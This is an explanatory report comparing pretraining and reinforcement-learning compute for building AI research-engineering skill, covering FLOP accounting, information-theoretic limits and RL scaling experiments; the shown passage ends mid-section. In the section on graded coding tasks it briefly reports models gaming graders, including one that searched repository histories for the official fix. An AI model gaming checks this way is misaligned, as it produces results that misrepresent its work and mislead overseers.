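# Pretraining compute and reinforcement-learning compute as routes to AI research-engineering ability

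## What pretraining and reinforcement learning are, and how their compute is counted

AI developers train large language models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, in two main stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of writing and code. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks, such as repairing a faulty program, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Both stages use the same kind of chips, which are scarce, so developers who want AI to do the engineering work of AI research have to decide whether to use additional computing power, or compute, for a larger pretraining run or for more practice on coding tasks.

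*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes one camp that wants to build stronger models from human text and another that wants models to learn from their own attempts. It traces the disagreement to the unsettled question of whether RL mostly sharpens habits a model already has, which would favor putting compute into pretraining, or can discover new skills, which would favor RL. The dispute is about where additional compute should go. Hardly anyone proposes skipping pretraining for language models, because a model with random parameters would almost never produce a correct answer for RL to reinforce. The dispute also matters for forecasts, since a compute requirement estimate (an estimate of the training compute at which AI could automate a stated share of AI research) depends on assumptions about what each kind of compute contributes.

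### Pretraining

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training compares those probabilities with the token that follows. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) uses the example "I really like chocolate". The model is given the first three words, and its penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to "chocolate". A probability of 50% gives a penalty of 0.69, and 5% gives 3.0. The pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average penalty over many tokens of unseen text, so a lower loss means better predictions.

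Each training step has a forward pass, in which the model computes its predictions, and a backward pass, in which the software calculates how a small change in each parameter (one of the model's billions of adjustable numbers) would change the loss. The software then adjusts every parameter slightly to lower the loss. Training on trillions of tokens produces a base model, which can continue a piece of code or an argument, but nobody has yet trained it to complete a whole task.

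All training after this stage is called post-training. It includes RL and supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates worked examples under the same next-token loss. In Raschka's account, pretraining supplies knowledge, post-training gives the model access to it, and the harness (the software that runs the model's commands) lets the model apply it. This is a reasonable first picture, but it leaves little room for RL to add anything new, which is a disputed position.

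### Reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check

The unit of RL is the rollout, which is one attempt at a task, from the prompt to the scored result. According to Wolfe's *RL Scaling Laws for LLMs*, the most common algorithm in published work on reasoning models is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares several rollouts of the same task. *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), Microsoft AI's training report on its first in-house reasoning model, describes one version of GRPO in full.

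The model makes 128 attempts at a task and a grader scores each one. The software subtracts the group's average score from each attempt's score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If 32 of the 128 attempts pass, and a pass scores 1 and a failure 0, each pass gets a value of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. The update makes every token in the passing attempts more probable and every token in the failing ones less probable, with limits on how far one batch can move the model. The adjusted model then generates the next batch.

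If all 128 attempts pass, or all fail, every value is zero and the model learns nothing from the task, so a task's difficulty matters. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI laboratories and at start-ups that build RL tasks, and several asked for a pass rate of at least 2 or 3%. Microsoft AI first tries each task 16 times and drops it unless between 5% and 80% of those attempts succeed, which uses compute even on the tasks it drops.

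For a mathematics problem, the grader may only need to compare two numbers, but programming requires a more complex set-up. An agentic coding environment is software that lets a model read files, run commands and edit code, and gives it a score, usually from tests. Microsoft AI packages each problem as a container, a sealed bundle that holds a snapshot of a real code repository, the other software it needs, and a written description of the fault. The model has two tools, one for shell commands and one for editing files. The environment runs each command the model writes and adds the output to the text the model reads before writing the next one. The attempt ends when the model stops calling tools or reaches a limit on steps, time or length.

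Then the grader runs tests that the model has not seen. Some of them failed before the repair and must now pass, while others passed before and must still pass. *SWE-World* (2026) states the usual rule, which sets the reward at 1 if all the required tests pass and at 0 otherwise. Models find ways around such graders. For example, Microsoft AI had to delete later entries from the repositories' histories because the model would search them for the official fix.

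Researchers measure success on these tasks with pass@1, the share of problems a model solves in one attempt, or pass@k, the share it solves at least once in k attempts. The gap between the two is evidence in the dispute over what RL does, because training that only makes a model more reliable at what it could already do raises pass@1 but leaves pass@k roughly unchanged for large k.

### The counting rules

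Training compute is counted in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation. For a model with N parameters, a forward pass takes about 2N FLOP per token, because each parameter is used in roughly one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass takes about twice as much, or 4N. The total is about 6N FLOP per token, so pretraining on D tokens takes about 6ND FLOP (*Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, 2025).

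N here is the number of active parameters, meaning those the model uses to process a given token. Many current models are "mixtures of experts", which send each token through only a small part of the network. Microsoft's base model has 962 billion parameters but uses only 34.7 billion for each token, so pretraining it on 30 trillion tokens took about 6.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

RL uses compute both to generate rollouts and to learn from them. Generating a rollout needs only forward passes, which take 2N FLOPs per token. Learning from it needs a forward and a backward pass, which together take 6N FLOPs per token. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) gives the total as 2N times the tokens sampled plus 6N times the tokens used in updates. When every sampled token goes into an update, the total is 8N FLOPs per token, which is the figure *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses.

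Pretraining a hypothetical model with N = 100 billion parameters on D = 20 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10¹¹ × 2 × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A rollout of 30,000 tokens, about the length of a long piece of mathematical reasoning, takes 8 × 10¹¹ × 3 × 10⁴ = 2.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. Ten million such rollouts use 2% as much compute as pretraining, and 500 million use the same amount. The number needed to match pretraining falls in proportion as rollouts get longer.

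| Tokens per rollout | FLOP per rollout | Rollouts that equal pretraining | Cost of 10 million rollouts, as a share of pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 2.4 × 10¹⁶ | 500 million | 2% |
| 200,000 | 1.6 × 10¹⁷ | 75 million | 13% |
| 1,000,000 | 8 × 10¹⁷ | 15 million | 67% |

The longer lengths are realistic for coding. Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026), in *Divergent Paths*, put typical agent rollouts at 100,000 to more than 500,000 tokens. Lambert (2026), in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, shows a Microsoft AI chart of a million production rollouts in which the median software-engineering attempt took 93 minutes and 249 turns. Lambert guesses that attempts on this scale run to millions of tokens. A developer that moves from short problems to long ones can therefore use many times more RL compute without adding any tasks.

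Researchers count different things in their published RL compute totals. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* counts 6N per token and has no separate term for generation. Shen and colleagues count 10N, since their method also runs a frozen reference copy of the model over each rollout to measure how far the trained model has drifted from it. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) counts 10N or 12N, depending on whether the software recomputes the old probabilities in an extra pass. Two papers could therefore report totals for the same run that differ by a factor of two.

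Discarding rollouts widens the gap. If filtering removes three quarters of the generated tokens, each token that reaches an update takes 8N FLOPs to generate and 6N to learn from, for a total of 14N. This count also assumes that the model processes each token only once, which in long agent rollouts requires the system to store its earlier work between turns. Microsoft AI reports that it could reuse stored work 97 to 98% of the time. Without storage, the model would process over a hundred times as many tokens in a 249-turn rollout that grew by the same amount each turn.

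FLOP counts are also a poor measure of how long chips are busy. In Microsoft's largest RL job, 4,096 of the 4,864 chips (84%) generated rollouts and the other 768 did the learning. Under the 8N rule, generation accounts for only a quarter of the arithmetic, so if every rollout was used for learning, each generating chip did about a sixteenth as much counted arithmetic as each learning chip. Chips that generate text token by token tend to reach their memory limits long before their arithmetic limits, and some wait for a test suite to finish. Pretraining also leaves capacity unused (Microsoft's run used about 20% of its chips' rated speed), but the RL share, meaning the fraction of a model's total training compute that goes to RL, is usually larger in chip-hours than in FLOP. It is therefore hard to interpret unless the developer names the unit.

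The rules leave out some compute and spending. Many environments use another language model as a grader, and Lambert cites an OpenAI figure of about 20% extra inference compute for monitoring what its models do. Barber and Denain heard prices of $200 to $2,000 per task, while the company Mechanize estimates that a developer spends about $2,400 on compute for each task in RL. The rules also cover just one finished run, but the research group Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and other research instead of final training runs.

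### What research-engineering ability means

Research-engineering ability is skill at the practical work of AI research, which means writing and debugging training code, running experiments and improving results. It overlaps only partly with general coding skill. A programmer who fixes a bug in a web server can usually find out within minutes whether the fix works. When a training run stops improving, there is no test suite to identify the cause, which might be the data, the learning rate or a rounding error on one chip. Testing each guess takes an experiment that uses compute and gives a noisy result.

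Choosing research directions means deciding which questions are worth running experiments on, and it may take months to find out whether a choice was good. A model could be excellent at getting a proposed method to run and still have poor judgement about which methods to propose.

These differences affect which tasks RL can be used to train. In an early 2025 article, Epoch AI separates "pure reasoning tasks", whose answers a computer can check easily, from work that depends on empirical feedback, and places a significant fraction of AI research and development in the second group. The boundary is not fixed, because some real research engineering can be scored automatically. Barber and Denain report that one company pays outsiders to build environments that include tasks based on the nanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model to a set loss as fast as possible. Nobody has an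 equally quick way to score a choice of research direction, so progress on speedruns is weak evidence about research judgement.

A capability index is a single score fitted to results on many benchmarks. Epoch AI publishes one (the ECI), and Anthropic has its own (the AECI). Such an index doesn't separate research engineering from other abilities, so a rise may reflect better research engineering, or better mathematics and general knowledge.

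### Why the two routes are hard to separate

It is difficult to separate the compute of each stage and determine which stage produced the skill, partly because developers use mid-training, a stage between pretraining and post-training. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term has no standard definition and uses it for any intermediate phase, typically one with more specialised data such as code and mathematics. *ReMiT* (2026) describes the same shift from general web text towards code, science and reasoning. *OctoThinker* (2025) includes preparing the model for post-training among the stage's purposes. Microsoft's mid-training used 3.55 trillion tokens, about 12% on top of its main pretraining run. The 6ND rule counts this compute as ordinary next-token training, although its purpose is largely to make the later RL work.

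Training data can also come from RL. Barber and Denain report that labs feed successful rollouts back into mid-training as examples to imitate. Epoch AI similarly notes that reasoning models' correct solutions can serve as training text for models that never go through the same RL. A base model trained on such text may be good at debugging because an earlier model practised debugging, and readers cannot tell this from its pretraining loss. Microsoft kept text written by language models out of its pretraining data as far as it could, so its base model gives a cleaner comparison than one trained on other models' output.

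Distillation trains one model on the outputs of another, which transfers a large amount of skill at once. Microsoft AI used RL to train separate specialists for science and mathematics, for agentic coding, and for helpfulness and safety, then trained a single model to imitate all three. It used the same technique to transfer progress to each new base model, and found that roughly a million reasoning traces were enough to match the teacher. In the illustration above, learning from a million traces of 30,000 tokens would take 1.8 × 10²² FLOP, or 0.15% of pretraining, however much RL the teacher had needed. Counting only the final model's own RL would therefore miss nearly all of the RL that produced its skills.

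Inference compute is the compute a finished model uses to answer questions, at about 2N FLOP per token. RL tends to increase it by producing models that write much more before giving a final answer. Microsoft raised the maximum length of a rollout from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens during training. When a model scores higher after RL, part of the gain may come from better use of each token and part from using more tokens, which takes extra compute on every question. Length alone does not explain the gain, though. Epoch AI observes that earlier models such as the original GPT-4 gained little when users merely asked them to think for longer, so RL seems to have made the extra tokens more useful.

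### From a small add-on to a main use of compute

For most of the history of language models, RL was a finishing step. Lambert treats OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT recipe as the standard one. OpenAI trained a model to imitate human demonstrations, trained a second model to predict which answers people prefer, and then used RL to push the first model towards those answers. The aim was to make the model respond helpfully more than to give it new abilities, and the compute was small compared with pretraining.

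That changed in September 2024 with OpenAI's o1, which was trained on mathematics and coding problems with checkable answers and improved as its RL compute grew. Spending on RL was still modest at first. Epoch AI reported an estimate of about $1 million for the RL phase of R1, which the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek released in January 2025, at a time when leading laboratories often spent tens of millions on pretraining one model. According to figures quoted by Wolfe, RL for R1-Zero, the version trained only by RL after pretraining, used 3.75% as much compute as pretraining, and RL compute grew more than tenfold between o1 and its successor o3.

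The analysis firm SemiAnalysis says that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and that 18 months of the company's progress therefore came from post-training and RL alone. If true, this is about the closest the industry has come to a natural experiment, but the claim comes from outside OpenAI. SemiAnalysis adds that Anthropic, xAI and especially Google made significant gains from larger pretraining over the same period.

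Lambert reproduces a SemiAnalysis estimate of how OpenAI and Anthropic, combined, divide their compute. In that estimate, pretraining falls from 67% of all compute in early 2024 to 7% at the end of 2026, while post-training and RL rise from 5% to 55%. The most recent quarters are projections. The percentages cover everything the two companies run, including serving models to customers, so they do not give the RL share of any single model.

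## How much a model can learn per unit of compute in theory

A simple way to compare the two routes is to count the information each supplies per FLOP. In pretraining, a model receives the correct token after every prediction, while in RL on a pass/fail task it receives only one result per rollout. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an essay on the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's website, the philosopher Toby Ord estimates that an hour of RL gives a model between a thousandth and a millionth as much information as an hour of pretraining. The arithmetic holds up well, but its implications for capability are much less clear.

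### Counting the bits

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes/no question when both answers are equally likely. Picking one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits, so pretraining can reveal at most about that much per token. Real text reveals less because it is more predictable than random tokens. Ord puts the information per token at about 11 bits once the model has learned how common each token is, and at about 3 bits for most of training, when the model can predict a lot from context.

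As a check, Ord divides the storage in GPT-4's parameters, taken as 3 × 10¹³ bits, by 10¹³ training tokens and again gets 3 bits per token. This is weak support because it counts all of the roughly 30 bits used to store each parameter. *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), by John Schulman and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines, cites research in which networks stored about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter. At that rate, GPT-4 could have kept only 0.2 bits per token. Ord may therefore overestimate how much a model learns in pretraining by a factor of ten or so, but that error would still be small compared with the gap in question.

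For RL, suppose the model passes a task with probability p. A pass then carries −log₂ p bits and a failure carries −log₂(1 − p) bits, because rarer results are more informative. The average is the entropy of the result:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A pass-or-fail result carries the most information on average, 1 bit, when the probability of passing, p, is 0.5. At p = 0.01, a pass carries 6.6 bits but happens only 1% of the time, and a failure carries 0.014 bits, so the average is about 0.08 bits.

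A 30,000-token rollout therefore supplies at most 1 bit, whereas 30,000 tokens of pretraining text supply 90,000 bits, at 3 bits per token. The gap per FLOP is slightly wider, since RL takes 8N FLOP per token and pretraining takes 6N. Pretraining supplies 3/(6N) bits per FLOP and RL supplies H(p)/(8NL), where L is the rollout's length in tokens. The ratio of pretraining to RL is therefore 4L/H(p).

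| Tokens per rollout | Pretraining's advantage in bits per FLOP, 50% success | The same, 1% success |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4,000 | 50,000 |
| 30,000 | 120,000 | 1.5 million |
| 200,000 | 800,000 | 9.9 million |
| 1,000,000 | 4 million | 50 million |

Schulman's post also proves that the limit applies regardless of model size. In policy-gradient methods, the family that includes GRPO, each update is a direction multiplied by the advantage, which is the attempt's score relative to its group's. The direction depends on the tokens the model wrote. The model wrote them before the grader scored them, so the direction contains no new information about what the grader rewards. That information comes only through the advantage, which carries at most log₂ B bits if it has B possible values.

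The proof applies only to what the model learns about the reward. A coding rollout also contains error messages and test output, which carry a lot of information about how software behaves. Policy-gradient training does not teach the model to predict this text, but another algorithm could. Thinking Machines notes that the limit of about one bit may apply only to policy-gradient methods.

### Longer tasks and the right difficulty

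The table shows why research engineering is a hard case for RL. Ord starts with DeepSeek's R1, whose first version used about 12,000 tokens per competition mathematics problem and whose May 2025 release used 23,000. For longer tasks, Ord uses tests by the evaluation group METR, which allowed OpenAI's o3 about 16 million tokens per task, input and output combined. With that allowance, o3 completed half of the tasks that take people about an hour and a half. Ord guesses that a typical attempt needed a million output tokens, which would mean the model learns less than one bit per million tokens of RL. If a research-engineering task also requires the model to train a small network, that training adds compute that the 8N rule leaves out.

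Splitting the work into short tasks helps only if the tasks are difficult enough. AI podcaster Dwarkesh Patel focused on this difficulty requirement in *bits per sample*, an essay from late 2025. He writes bits per FLOP as samples per FLOP multiplied by bits per sample. Long rollouts reduce the first factor, and a success rate near 0 or 1 reduces the second.

Patel's graph of the second factor wrongly puts RL ahead whenever p is above one half, because it compares H(p) with −log p, the surprise of seeing the correct answer. Anyone who knows the correct answer also knows whether a guess was right, so on average the answer must carry at least as much information as the pass/fail result. Patel also assumes that every tenfold rise in the success rate takes the same amount of compute, although scaling laws describe average loss rather than success rates. Neither problem undermines Patel's broader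 point that a weak model may spend most of its training on a hard task at success rates where RL teaches it almost nothing.

Low success rates also make the updates erratic. With 128 attempts, the chance that none will pass is 28% at p = 0.01 and 88% at p = 0.001, and when none pass, the model learns nothing from the group. When only one attempt passes, it dominates the update. This fits Microsoft AI's practice of keeping tasks with success rates between 5% and 80%. Those two limits correspond to 0.29 and 0.72 bits per attempt, respectively.

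A model also gets little information from easy tasks. If it already succeeds 99% of the time, it gets only 0.08 bits per attempt, so the last gains in reliability take a lot of compute. Those gains matter because a long piece of engineering depends on many steps that each have to work. Patel's framing also makes pretraining and RL look less like competing routes, because a better base model passes more often and so gets more information from each rollout. A developer might therefore get more out of RL by using more compute for pretraining.

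### Whether all bits are worth the same

Most of the information in pretraining data has little to do with research engineering. Ord's example is the exact wording of a hastily written online comment, which contains as many bits of information as any equally unpredictable text. A pass/fail result, by contrast, is always about the task. Patel adds that even when the web contains instructions for a job, it rarely contains the train of thought of someone making a mistake, noticing it and recovering.

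*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) starts from the claim that RL can produce strong gains in as few as ten updates, which would be surprising if the raw number of bits were decisive. It suggests that next-token training pulls the model towards many details at once, and that most of these are noise that drowns out the few that determine success. It also claims that imitating a model's own successful rollouts works less well than RL, even though imitation supplies a signal on every token. The essay describes itself as speculative and gives no measurements, but a controlled experiment is consistent with its argument.

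In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba, on grade-school math problems. They froze the model's weights and trained only a few added numbers, which fixed random matrices spread across its layers. With 13 numbers (26 bytes in total), RL raised accuracy from 76% to 91%, compared with 83% for supervised fine-tuning. With 120 numbers, RL reached 95% and supervised fine-tuning 84%.

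Their explanation is that the reward separates useful features from useless ones. Attempts at the same problem differ in wording, layout and method. Over many attempts, updates toward the features associated with passing accumulate, and the rest tend to cancel. Imitating a worked solution doesn't show a model which features mattered, so it has to use its limited capacity on all of them.

The comparison is imperfect because the supervised runs used solutions that the model had not generated. The tasks were also all mathematical, and Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems. Meta's Llama models needed roughly ten times as many trained parameters to reach the same performance.

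### How small an update can be

If RL supplies few bits, a small change to the model should be enough to hold them. Thinking Machines tested this with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small add-on and leaves the original parameters unchanged. In RL on mathematics problems, even the smallest standard add-on (rank 1) worked as well as training the whole model. One run made 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 problems. Each attempt supplied at most one bit, for a total of about 320,000 bits, and the add-on had 3 million parameters. By the same count, DeepSeek's R1-Zero learned at most 5.3 million bits, or about two thirds of a megabyte, from the results of its 5.3 million attempts.

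This suggests that the model mostly had the skills before RL, and that RL changed how often it used them, though experiments that vary both pretraining and RL are better evidence on whether RL adds new abilities. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model's parameters already contain the knowledge needed for grade-school problems, and that RL may only have to change the style of the answer, for instance by making it longer. On harder problems, training only a few parameters recovered less of the gain from full RL training. Across six mathematics benchmarks, full RL training raised the model's average score from 40.3 to 55.2, while training 13 parameters raised it to 50.1 and training 196 raised it to 53.2.

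Programming shows a similar pattern. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) used RL to train add-ons for a 4-billion-parameter model in mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries. They then condensed what each add-on had learned into an update that was on average 14,796 times more compressible and kept 84 to 97% of the performance. An update that small cannot memorise many answers, which let them prove that the improvement carries over to new tasks of the same kind. Their programming tasks were self-contained problems with unit tests, much simpler than work in a large repository.

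Zhu and colleagues' method also shows that the size of an update is a poor guide to the compute used to find it. They used a larger add-on for exploration and compressed the result only afterwards. When they trained the tiny update directly with RL for the same number of steps, its rewards were about 10% lower on average.

### Denser rewards

One bit per rollout is also partly a design choice, because a grader can give partial credit, for example by scoring how much a model speeds up a training run instead of whether it reaches a target. Ord notes that a 32-bit score could carry up to 32 bits, but doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from it. Patel discusses graders that judge a rollout's intermediate steps, and says DeepSeek had trouble making them work.

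A model can train on its own attempts without such sparse feedback. In Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* (2025), a student model writes the rollout and a stronger teacher grades every token. Maginative's *Thinking Machines Claims 30x Cost Cut for Training AI Models* reports that a student reached 70% on a competition mathematics test with 1,800 GPU hours, compared with 17,920 for RL. This suggests that sparse feedback increases the compute RL needs, but distillation requires a teacher that already has the skill.

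Dong, Dong and colleagues (June 2025) introduced Reinforcement Pre-Training, which takes its rewards from ordinary text. The model reads a passage, reasons at length about what comes next, and then predicts it. The reward is 1 if the prediction exactly matches the continuation up to a token boundary, and 0 otherwise. They applied this to a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, using 4,428 competition mathematics problems and their solutions. A smaller model filtered out positions that were easy to predict, and the reasoning model was trained with eight rollouts for each remaining position.

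Accuracy on the hardest tokens rose from 20.4% with standard prediction to 23.8%. After a further round of ordinary RL, the trained model scored 58.3%, compared with 52.7% for the original. A third model, which had continued standard pretraining on the same text, scored only 13.0%. This looks more like the result of damage to a reasoning model than a fair test of pretraining, since the model's score had fallen from 51.2% to 10.7% before the final RL began.

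Reinforcement Pre-Training can turn almost any text into a source of checkable tasks, which would otherwise be scarce. But each rollout's reward still gives at most one bit of information, and the model may write thousands of tokens to get it, whereas standard pretraining would simply have shown it the correct token.

*RLP* (Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues, 2025) replaced the pass/fail reward with a graded one. The model writes a short chain of reasoning, then predicts the next token. The reward is the log-probability it gives the true token, minus the log-probability given by a slowly updated copy of the model that does no reasoning. If the probability is 40% with reasoning and 10% without, the reward is ln 4, or about 1.39. On a 1.7-billion-parameter model with matched FLOP, RLP averaged 42.9% on mathematics and science tests, compared with 35.7% for Reinforcement Pre-Training.

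They also compared it with standard pretraining at equal FLOP. Standard pretraining could process 35 times as much text, yet it averaged 38.0%, compared with 43.4% for the other method. This is a direct counterexample to ranking training methods by how many correct tokens they reveal per FLOP. However, the model was small and already pretrained, and none of the tests involved agentic coding.

### From bits to capability

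Capability per FLOP is bits per FLOP multiplied by capability per bit. Ord's argument puts a ceiling on bits per FLOP for pass/fail RL, but capability per bit can vary enormously. The 26-byte update holds only 208 bits and raised a test score by 15 percentage points, while the same number of bits about web comments might add nothing. A millionfold difference in information therefore does not imply a millionfold difference in capability. Ord accepts much of this and warns that a higher ceiling does not guarantee that a model learns more, but still sees the bound as consistent with the poor returns estimated from benchmark curves in *how well does rl scale*.

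The ceiling is more informative about knowledge that a model has to store piece by piece, such as the functions in a software library or the many ways a training run can fail. In the earlier illustration, ten million rollouts of 200,000 tokens used 13% as much compute as pretraining. Their pass/fail results carry at most ten million bits, about as much as 3.3 million of the 20 trillion pretraining tokens. Most such knowledge must therefore come from pretraining, mid-training, or documentation the model reads during the task. However, a few bits can reinforce a habit that the model already shows occasionally, such as running the tests before submitting.

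The trend towards longer tasks also lowers the maximum bits per FLOP. Going from 30,000 to a million tokens per rollout lowers it 33-fold, so each result would have to be worth 33 times as much for returns to hold steady. That is possible, since completing a long project takes many good decisions, but a single passing result does not show which decisions were good.

Ord's best guess is that the shortage of information limits the breadth of a model's skills more than their depth. RL would then make models very good at the tasks developers choose, but improve their other abilities less than pretraining used to. In AI research, models would improve faster at debugging and speedruns than at choosing research directions. Ord's main precedent is DeepMind's game-playing work, in which training on one Atari game usually made it harder to learn another. However, those agents learned from scratch,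 while a language model starts RL with the broad abilities it gained in pretraining.

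## Experiments that scale reinforcement learning on a fixed base model

Researchers can directly measure how another thousand GPU-hours of RL changes a model's score, which can't be worked out from a limit on bits per FLOP alone. They train one model with RL for longer and longer, testing it along the way on problems held out of training. If the scores follow a regular curve, known as a scaling law, researchers can use the early part of a run to forecast the rest.

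In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), mostly at Meta, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to study how reinforcement learning (RL) scales. They briefly trained an 8-billion-parameter model with supervised fine-tuning, then with RL on a set of about 53,000 mathematics problems, with 1,000 held out for testing. A standard update used 48 problems with 16 attempts at each, and an attempt could run to about 14,000 tokens. Every 100 updates, they measured the average pass rate on the held-out problems.

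### An S-shaped curve instead of a power law

Pretraining loss follows a power law, which for compute C has the form L(C) = L∞ + D/C^b. L∞ is the loss that no amount of training removes, and D and b are fitted constants. Every doubling of compute removes the same fraction of whatever loss remains above L∞. RL results usually come as a pass rate, which cannot exceed 1, and Khatri and colleagues fitted a sigmoid, or S-shaped curve, instead:

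R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the pass rate at the start of the run. A is the ceiling, which the pass rate approaches as compute grows without limit. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain, A − R₀. The exponent B sets how steeply the curve climbs around that midpoint. Together, B and C_mid describe how efficiently the run approaches A.

Far beyond C_mid, the sigmoid becomes a power law that approaches the ceiling A, so the two forms differ mainly in the early and middle parts of a run, which are the parts that matter for forecasting. When the researchers fitted a power law to their longest run between 1,500 and 50,000 GPU-hours, it gave a ceiling of 1.0, meaning that the model would eventually solve every problem. Starting the fit at 5,000 hours lowered the ceiling to 0.74. The sigmoid gave 0.645 both times, and the run leveled off near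 0.65.

Pretraining scaling laws usually compare separate runs in which the model and its data grow together, whereas the RL curve follows one model of fixed size as it trains repeatedly on the same problems. Some levelling off is therefore to be expected, however effective RL is.

### A worked example

The longest run used 100,000 GPU-hours, and its fitted values were A = 0.645, B = 1.70 and C_mid = 10,909 GPU-hours. With these values, a run that has used C GPU-hours has reached 1/(1 + (10,909/C)^1.70) of the possible gain. At 25,000 GPU-hours, (10,909/C)^1.70 is 0.244, so the run has reached 1/1.244, or about 80%, of the possible gain.

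| GPU-hours | Share of possible gain reached | Added by the last doubling (points) | Added per 1,000 GPU-hours (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,125 | 11% | – | – |
| 6,250 | 28% | 17 | 5.5 |
| 12,500 | 56% | 28 | 4.5 |
| 25,000 | 80% | 25 | 2.0 |
| 50,000 | 93% | 13 | 0.5 |
| 100,000 | 98% | 5 | 0.09 |
| 200,000 (extrapolated) | 99% | 2 | 0.02 |

The gain per GPU-hour peaks at roughly 4,900 GPU-hours and then falls by a factor of more than fifty. On the usual graph, which plots compute on a logarithmic axis, the curve is steepest at C_mid, after the gain per GPU-hour has peaked. In real runs, performance also rises quickly and almost linearly during the first pass through the problems, a period that Khatri and colleagues exclude from their fits. Anyone who stops a run early therefore sees only the period when RL improves the model fastest.

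### How good the forecasts were

In the main test, the researchers fitted the curve to the first 50,000 hours of the longest run and compared it with the remaining 50,000. The later scores were close to the curve. The researchers repeated the test with Llama 4 Scout, a larger mixture-of-experts model from Meta, fitting up to 16,000 hours and predicting up to 45,000. They also repeated it with a set of 16,000-hour runs, fitting on the first half. These forecasts were also accurate.

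These forecasts are easier than they look because the runs had already made most of their possible gains before the prediction began. By the fitted curves, the share was 93% for the longest run and about 90% for Scout and for the standard 16,000-hour run. If the 8-billion-parameter model had started at a pass rate of 34.5% (an assumption that makes the possible gain a round 30 points), the second 50,000 hours would have added about 1.4 points, which is less than the 2-point error margin on the ceiling estimated from three repeats of the standard run. The test is still somewhat informative, since the power law failed badly on the same data. It shows that a stable run flattens where the curve predicts, but it provides little evidence about whether a ceiling can be forecast from the first tenth of a run.

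*Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) fits the same sigmoid to results from a theorem-proving model and treats the fit with similar caution. The fitted ceiling moved by only 1.1% when the researchers dropped part of the data, but they treat the estimate as a supplement to long runs because the true ceiling cannot be observed.

### Raising the ceiling and reaching it sooner

An improvement to an RL recipe can lower C_mid or raise B, which reduces the compute needed to reach the same score. It can also raise A, which allows a score that the old recipe would never reach however long it ran. A change can improve compute efficiency while lowering A, or the reverse, so a recipe that scores lower in a small test may score higher in a large one.

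| Run in Khatri and colleagues | A | B | C_mid (GPU-hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard recipe, 8-billion-parameter model | 0.610 | 1.92 | 2,542 |
| Attempts of up to 32,000 tokens | 0.645 | 1.89 | 11,272 |
| Batch of 2,048 instead of 768 | 0.645 | 1.70 | 10,909 |
| 32 attempts per problem, same total batch | 0.595 | 2.07 | 2,936 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.710 | 1.65 | 4,242 |

Longer attempts and larger batches each more than quadrupled the compute needed to reach the curve's midpoint and raised the ceiling by 3.5 points. Changing the number of attempts per problem made little difference. Using the larger model, Scout, raised the ceiling most, and Scout passed the smaller model's best score with a sixth of the RL compute that the smaller model used.

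Whether changes to the algorithm affected the fitted ceiling depended on how the researchers tested them. They first added changes one at a time to a basic recipe, in runs of about 4,000 hours. Computing the model's final layer at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Two newer loss functions (the formulas that turn scores into updates) also performed much better than the older one. The researchers then combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL and removed them one at a time, in runs of 16,000 hours. Every ceiling stayed within the 2-point margin, and going back to the old loss function lowered only B, from 2.01 to 1.77.

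So higher precision and a different loss function raised the ceiling of a fragile recipe but barely changed that of a robust one, probably because the parts of a recipe can compensate for each other's weaknesses. The old loss is sensitive to tiny mismatches between the software that generates attempts and the software that trains on them, and higher precision removes those mismatches. The basic recipe also became unstable after about 3,500 hours, so some of its low ceilings may reflect runs that were about to break down. The paper is not quite consistent about what affects the ceiling, since its abstract lists the choice of problems over time among the things that mainly affect efficiency, while the body reports that dropping problems the model had already mastered raised the ceiling.

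*A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026), a review of this literature, lists training data, grader quality, context length and architecture among the factors that can raise or lower the performance ceiling. It lists loss design, sampling and precision as factors that affect efficiency. This classification fits the second round of tests better than the first.

### Larger models and repeated problems

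Khatri and colleagues compared only two model sizes. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* covers seven, from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, all from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. Its researchers trained 63 models with GRPO on more than 50,000 mathematics problems and tested them on 500 others. They define test loss L as one minus the pass rate, and fit a straight line on logarithmic axes:

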